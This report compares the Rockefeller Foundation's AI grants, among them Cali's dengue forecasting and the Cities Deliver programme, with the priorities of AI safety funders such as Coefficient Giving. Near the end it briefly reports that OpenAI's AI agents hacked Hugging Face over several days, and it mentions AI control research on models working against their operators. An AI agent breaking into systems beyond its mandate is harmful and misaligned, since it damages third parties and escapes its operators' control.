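In Cali, the foundation funded Universidad Icesi to build a forecasting system called Dengue.AI, which began in December 2024. Universidad Icesi's *The dual architecture of Dengue.IA Cali* (2026) describes the system's two parts. The first divides the city into 174 areas of one square kilometre and estimates each area's outbreak risk up to three weeks ahead. It uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data, and its key predictor is the number of cases four weeks earlier. Satellite data make up for poor local climate records.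 The second part recommends responses, such as fumigating, visiting households or cleaning storm drains, and draws on the judgement of 14 experts.

The foundation's headline result for Cali is 93 per cent, but it is unclear what this figure measures. The Rockefeller Foundation's *DengueAI* (2026) calls it "effectiveness", while the foundation's *AI is Preventing the Next Outbreak* calls it "accuracy". If only 7 areas in 100 had an outbreak in a given week, a program that always forecast "no outbreak" would be 93 per cent accurate but useless. A health department needs to know what share of real outbreaks the system catches and how many of its alarms are false. During a three-month validation, experts from the university and the city's health department reviewed 91 priority zones and found that the system correctly identified increased risk in more than 90 per cent of cases. This is encouraging,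 but the reviewers came from the institution that built the system and the one that will use it. If the review covered only zones the system had flagged, it could not have revealed outbreaks the system missed.

The claim that AI is preventing outbreaks goes beyond the evidence. Cali signed the agreement for its health department to run the system only in May 2026. Cases had already been falling steadily because of other public health measures, as the city acknowledged in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Cali Takes Action Against Dengue* (2025), so a further fall would not by itself show that the forecasts had helped. The city could test whether they help by acting on them in some districts first and comparing those districts with the rest.

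The non-profit Turn.io and Cape Town's data analysts built three WhatsApp tools for the city, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Opening the Door to Civic Participation in Cape Town*. One turns technical data into short alerts for ward councillors. Another lets residents report a problem by voice or text in their own language, and AI sorts the reports by city service. TechMoran's *Rockefeller Foundation Channels $133 Mln into Africa as Development Financing Tightens* (2026) reported that the tools had reached about 100,000 people. It would be more informative to know how many of the reported problems the city fixed, and whether it fixed them faster than before.

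### Cities Deliver

The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation opened Cities Deliver on 14 October 2026, extending this approach to cities anywhere. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Cities Deliver* describes the $50 million as a joint commitment without listing each partner's share, so the full sum can't be added to Rockefeller's own spending on AI. RF Catalytic Capital, the foundation's charitable affiliate, makes the grants. Applications closed on 29 November, and the grants are due to run from May 2027 to April 2029.

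Grants range from $500,000 to $2 million, so the budget would cover between 25 and 100 of them, or fewer if running costs come out of the same money. Seed grants, of less than $1 million, fund a first pilot in a city. Scale grants, of $1 million or more, fund projects that already have early results. Grantees receive half the money at the start and the rest when they document a milestone midway.

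The partners hope to reach up to 100 million city residents. With 25 to 100 projects, each would have to reach between one and four million people on average, at 50 cents a person. The Cape Town tools reached about 100,000 people, and the Rio grant came to nearly $4 for each of the 53,000 people the project first targeted. Software costs less per person as more people use it, and everyone in a city can be counted as a beneficiary of a forecasting system. Cali's is "designed to benefit" 2.2 million people, most of whom will never use it directly. The target is achievable only if "reach" is defined loosely enough to include them.

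Nonprofit Brief's *Cities Deliver AI Grants* (2026) reported that a city government cannot lead an application or receive any of the money, but an official with authority over the service must confirm the city's interest in writing. Projects must serve vulnerable or underserved communities in health, economic mobility, environmental resilience or civic engagement. Grantees may not buy equipment, and they must release new software under an open licence. The ban on equipment will probably favour cities like Rio that already have good data systems, though poorer cities may need the help more.

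Proposals must also make meaningful use of recent generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Conventional machine learning alone does not qualify. Based on Universidad Icesi's description, the Cali forecasting system would probably not be eligible, although Shah named it as one of the successes when he launched the programme. The foundation plans to fund the system's extension to Cartagena through a follow-on grant.

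### Jobs, electricity and aid data

Three smaller partnerships date from the same autumn. One is the Institute for Human Flourishing in India, which opened in September 2026 with backing from the foundation, the Indian government and Schmidt Philanthropies, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *As World Leaders Gather at the UN*, the worry behind the institute is that the entry-level office and technology jobs that lifted many people into the middle class are becoming scarcer, while nearly 90 per cent of India's workforce is informal and attracts little investment in AI. The institute will test ways for people and AI to work together in real workplaces, and will track workers' experiences through an observatory on AI and jobs. It has promised to publish every finding from its workplace trials, whatever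 the outcome. That promise is valuable because the founders also say the institute will "prove what works", an aim that could favour reporting successes.

The Emergent Grid Project would use AI computing as a source of demand for electricity in African villages. Companies that build mini-grids, small local power networks, in these villages usually allow for future demand, so much of the power goes unused in the early years and the grids need subsidies. The Rockefeller Foundation announced that the Mission 300 Accelerator, which is part of RF Catalytic Capital, would place small amounts of computing equipment beside such grids and sell the computing power. The income could lower the cost of supplying the village. The accelerator expects the first trials, in countries including Sierra Leone, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo, to improve or expand electricity access for about 85,000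 people. Computers and households could compete for power as village demand grows. A planned independent evaluation is meant to check whether electricity stays affordable and reliable for residents.

ONE Data, part of the anti-poverty group the ONE Campaign, launched its Development Finance Observatory in October 2026 with $4 million from the Rockefeller Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Users can ask questions in ordinary language about aid, lending and debt. The foundation's *ONE Data Launches AI Platform That Transforms International Development Sector* claims that the platform prevents invented answers because users can trace every number to a source. Tracing guards against made-up figures, but it doesn't ensure that a figure correctly answers the user's question.

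### The conflict-of-interest objection

Several of these partners, or the people behind them, have money at stake in the spread of AI. This objection is easiest to assess for Cities Deliver. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) valued the foundation's stake at roughly $130 billion. The foundation's wealth therefore depends on demand for AI.

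Critics can argue that the programme enlarges OpenAI's market. Every project must use generative AI, so a proposal for more health inspectors or a better telephone line cannot win, however well it would serve residents. The call for proposals also treats it as a success if a city's budget takes over the costs of a Scale project, and the city may then pay an AI supplier for years. The direct gain would still be tiny, because the whole $50 million is about 0.04 per cent of the value of the stake and OpenAI would get only part of any business that followed. Influence is a more plausible benefit, since other cities may copy the projects and the Rockefeller name makes them more respectable.

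No grants have started, so nobody can yet show that the interest will distort decisions, for example by leading the partners to choose projects that make AI look good or to play down failures. RF Catalytic Capital, not the OpenAI Foundation, sets the size of the awards. This offers some protection but not complete independence, since Rockefeller has its own reasons to keep a wealthy partner happy.

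The partners argue that cities need money and technical knowledge, and that AI companies and their foundations have plenty of both. Anna Makanju of the OpenAI Foundation said the partnership would pair AI's potential with "deep local expertise". The foundation says its purpose is to spread the benefits of AI while helping society prepare for the problems it brings. If the money would otherwise stay invested in OpenAI, cities are better off with the grants.

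The partners can also point out that, as Nonprofit Brief reported, grantees need not use OpenAI's models and get no preference if they do. But the open-licence rule covers new software, not services from outside companies, so a city could have free use of its chatbot's code and still depend on one supplier's model.

Other funds give applicants more freedom to choose their tools. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, which could use any tool or none. Humanity AI (2026) gives priority to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, when a project depends on AI. At the other extreme, ONE Data's platform runs on Google's own Data Commons, and Google's philanthropic arm helped pay for it.

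The objection therefore shows a real conflict of interest but not misconduct. It is strongest against the requirement to use generative AI, which rules out cheaper or better-tested methods for no reason that would matter to a resident. The partners could drop that requirement and keep everything else.

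## How the foundation's AI priorities compare with those of AI safety funders

Rockefeller's AI funding has gone mostly to public services and development, with a smaller amount for rules and oversight. AI safety funders mainly try to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Both pay for governance work, but they differ in the harm a project has to address. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". A funder is safety-focused if it applies a test like this to most of its AI grants. A method of stopping thieves from copying a powerful model would pass the test, but a template that helps a US state buy software on fair terms would not.

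### Coefficient Giving and other safety-focused funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes.

Coefficient Giving judges possible causes by three criteria, which it explained in *Cause Selection*. Importance depends on how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. A problem is neglected if other funders, particularly large ones, give little to it relative to its size, and tractable if a donor can see a clear way to help make progress. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* contrasts this method with the common habit of choosing a cause out of familiarity or personal feeling.

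AI did well on importance and neglect from the start, but initially less well on tractability. According to Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, AI systems may soon outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, and could do serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of control. When the organisation began funding the field in 2015, very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about such risks. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalled that the early funding "felt highly speculative" and that the field lacked talent and a clear strategy. He wrote that by early 2025 more capable models had made it easier to study safety by experiment, leaving money and people as the main limits.

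The largest grants are for technical research. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. AI control aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is working against the people who run it.

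Safety funders also support governance work and training. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years, and the call for governance proposals invited work on legal liability, international agreements and AI companies' policies. The best-known training programme is MATS, which prepares people for careers in safety research. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

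Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. These figures are commitments, and grants such as Epoch's run for several years, so Coefficient Giving probably paid out less each year.

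The other safety-focused funders are much smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled largely from public information, puts Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $60 million for 2025 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, at $35 million. The bulletin's forecast of $350 million for Longview in 2026 is less reliable because it comes largely from doubling a mid-year figure. These funders often support the same groups. For example, the research organisation FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences.

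### Rockefeller and Coefficient Giving side by side

| | Rockefeller Foundation | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it worries about | Bias, misinformation, and poor communities missing out on AI | Catastrophe through misuse or loss of control of advanced AI |
| Intended beneficiaries | Particular groups, such as city residents, farmers and public employees | Humanity as a whole |
| Typical grantees | Universities and non-profits that work with governments | Safety research groups, policy groups and training programmes |
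| Grant size | About $110,000 to $350,000 for governance in 2021–22; $500,000 to $2 million in Cities Deliver, shared with the OpenAI Foundation | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first governance grant; up to $160 million for a research group |
| Sums for AI | More than $18 million in total by November 2025, over unstated years | $351 million committed in 2025; more than $1 billion expected for 2026 |
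| Links to AI companies | Partnership with the OpenAI Foundation | Donors' wealth and expected new donations depend partly on AI companies |

The sums for AI cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. Even if Rockefeller had spent its whole $18 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving would have committed about 19 times as much that year. The gap comes mainly from different priorities rather than different budgets. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, about three times what Rockefeller awarded, but about a third of that total went to AI safety, while at most about 5 per cent of Rockefeller's went to AI.

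First grants differ less in size than the totals do. A Cities Deliver grant provides between $250,000 and $1 million a year for two years, which is within Coefficient Giving's usual range for a new governance grantee. The gap widens when Coefficient Giving renews the grants it thinks are successful, sometimes at many times the original size.

Coefficient Giving is tied to the AI industry through the source of its money. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depended on AI companies going public, which would let shareholders sell their shares and donate the proceeds. Austin Chen, who founded the grants platform Manifund, wrote in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Anthropic had listed by late November. He suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn both had a lot of wealth tied to AI, and asked what would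 happen to the field if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value. One person he consulted thought it might not matter much, because safety funding would be far less valuable if AI had stalled.

There is also a risk while the companies prosper, since a donor who profits from AI has a reason to avoid measures that would slow it down. Tallinn's published priorities are some evidence that he does not avoid them. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, his priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, which are unlikely to raise AI companies' share prices.

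Rockefeller may have made no grants for work on catastrophic AI risk. A search of entries from 2021 and December 2024 in its grants database found none. The closest was the 2021 grant to Stanford for a competition in auditing AI systems. The search covered only a small sample of the database, which held 1,032 grants in early 2025, so it may have missed one. The foundation does fund work to prevent other kinds of catastrophe. Its 2021 entries include a $500,000 grant to the Milken Institute, made in June, towards an early warning system for pandemics.

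### Two funders at the University of Toronto

The Rockefeller Foundation and Open Philanthropy have both funded the University of Toronto, so their aims there can be compared. Open Philanthropy lists two Toronto grants under risks from advanced AI. One, for $80,000, supported Toryn Klassen's research on AI alignment. The other, for $520,000, was awarded in December 2020 and funded three students and a postdoctoral researcher to work with Professor Chris Maddison for four years on understanding, predicting and controlling machine learning systems, according to Good Ventures' *University of Toronto — Machine Learning Research*. That is $130,000 a year for four people, so the grant paid mostly for researchers' time.

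A year later Rockefeller gave the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute $350,000 to work out how to build systems for governing AI. Jamison Steeve, an adviser at the institute, told Jankovic that the partnership's aim was to develop governance models that countries with different legal and political systems could adopt.

Suppose a model behaves well in its developer's tests but badly once people start using it. Research like Maddison's might explain why, or help the developer predict it. The institute's work on governance might settle who has to test the model before release and who can order the developer to withdraw it. Regulators need tests that can detect the problem, and those tests are of limited use if companies can ignore the results.

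The two funders' interests have since overlapped at the Schwartz Reisman Institute. In January 2026 Good Ventures gave US$700,000 for the AI safety work of Geoffrey Hinton, who is based there and is a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI. According to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), the money lets him choose the events and conversations where he can do most for the cause. The gift therefore pays for public persuasion. It brings Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' total funding for AI safety at Toronto since 2020 to $1.3 million. Rockefeller's comparable spending consists of the $350,000 grant and one other.

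### Public-interest AI funders

Public-interest AI funders are mainly concerned with rights, democracy, work and accountability. Their largest joint effort is Humanity AI, a coalition that ten American foundations announced in October 2025, promising $500 million over five years. Most of that money seems likely to come through the members' own grants, such as the $10 million the MacArthur Foundation announced for groups including the AI Now Institute and the Brookings Institution. The shared fund is small so far. It awarded $8 million in May 2026 and set aside another $10 million for an open call.

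The Rockefeller Foundation was not a founding member of Humanity AI, and there is no sign that it has joined since. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* invited other funders to take part, but Humanity AI named the same ten founding partners when it announced its open call in September 2026.

Rockefeller and Humanity AI share some interests. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for DAIR, which Rockefeller supported in 2022. They differ most over whether to encourage people to use AI. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* excludes projects whose main purpose is to spread particular AI tools, and welcomes efforts to resist unwanted ones, such as a workers' campaign against AI surveillance. Cities Deliver, by contrast, requires every project to use generative AI. Humanity AI also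 limits its call to communities in the United States, while much of Rockefeller's work is in Latin America, Africa and India.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a closer match for Rockefeller because it funds both AI tools and oversight of them. Its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* reports $75.8 million in 149 grants for 2025, an average of about $509,000. Digital Green, which Rockefeller also backs, received $600,000 for its farming advice, and Amnesty International received $750,000, partly for a new global strategy on AI advocacy. A few grants come close to AI safety, including $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology to evaluate and reduce risks from large language models. *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (Cheney, 2025) describes the foundation as less interested in new technology than in helping communities and public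 institutions build what they need.

In one year, McGovern spent about four times the total Rockefeller had reported for all its AI investments up to then. Coefficient Giving committed between four and five times as much as McGovern that same year.

### The case for putting safety first

Supporters of safety funding argue that a catastrophe caused by advanced AI could harm nearly everyone, including the people a flood chatbot in Rio is supposed to protect, and might be impossible to reverse. Even a fairly small chance of it would then justify a lot of spending. Companies have weak incentives to pay for prevention. Hinton said that 99 per cent of corporate investment goes to making models smarter and 1 per cent to safety, though he gave no source. Coefficient Giving adds that money is worth more to organisations now than it will be in two years, because advanced AI may arrive within a few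 years and they need time to hire and plan.

The danger has also become easier to illustrate. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, over several days. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the hack. It was far from a catastrophe, but it was the kind of unintended behaviour that safety researchers had been warning about.

A foundation like Rockefeller can accept all this and still spend its money elsewhere. AI safety is much less neglected than it was in 2015. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is now staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Rockefeller's entire $18 million would add less than 2 per cent to what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Rockefeller also knows cities, farming and public health much better than it knows alignment research.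 And it is very hard to measure how much any single grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

That is a good reason for Rockefeller not to copy Coefficient Giving, but a weaker one for staying out of the field altogether. A research group that falls out with Coefficient Giving has few other funders of the same scale to turn to, and much of the field's funding depends on fortunes made in technology. Rockefeller's endowment predates the computer, so even modest grants from it could offer some independence.

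### The case for present needs and access

The argument for funding present needs is that AI is already changing people's lives and its benefits go first to those who can pay. City governments and small charities often lack the staff to use AI well or to question what a supplier sells them. McGovern's president, Vilas Dhar, wrote that communities are "not downstream consumers of innovation" and should help decide how people use it. Such work can also be checked sooner. A city can find out within a year or two whether residents read its flood warnings, and change the system if they don't.

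People who want to help the poor today can fund alternatives to AI, some of which have much better evidence. Coefficient Giving credits its global health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 to programmes chosen by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities. Of that, $2 billion is for expanding its malaria work. The 2026 share is $1 billion, about the same as the year's expected commitments to AI safety, so the largest safety funder is not ignoring present needs.

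This is a serious challenge to Rockefeller's AI tools. The dengue forecasts in Cali ought to be compared with spending the same money on more fumigation or household visits, but nobody has published such a comparison. The challenge is weaker for governance grants, because funding malaria treatment would not help a state official write an audit clause. It is also weaker for services a city will run anyway, where a small grant may improve how the city spends a much larger budget.

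### Where the agendas meet

Audits are the clearest overlap between the two sets of priorities. Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals listed third-party audits of AI companies, Rockefeller paid for Stanford's competition to design auditing systems, and Humanity AI accepts proposals for checking that AI systems work as intended. A safety-focused funder wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could evade its operators' control, while Rockefeller and Humanity AI are more likely to ask whether a system treats people fairly. But all of these audits need independent examiners with access to the system and someone with the power to act on the findings. A law that gave one kind of auditor access could also cover others.

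Rockefeller and the AI safety funders also both want governments to understand AI better. Coefficient Giving funds courses and fellowships that can include government staff, and has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Rockefeller works with US states through the AI Readiness Project. State officials mostly buy and use AI products, while the policies that interest Coefficient Giving mostly concern the companies that develop the most powerful models. Officials who learn to question a supplier's test results could use that skill in both kinds of work.

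Coefficient Giving has recently moved closer to Rockefeller's priorities by taking up its concern for poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's call for $10 million to $30 million of work on how advances in AI will affect health and well-being, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. The call covers research, policy and putting policies into practice, but it expressly excludes "AI for good" projects that develop new tools for specific health problems.

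Some donors support both agendas. Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropies back AI safety research as well as Rockefeller's institute on AI and jobs in India. The OpenAI Foundation shares the cost of Cities Deliver and will also spend an estimated $250 million on AI safety in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. That is five times the Cities Deliver budget.
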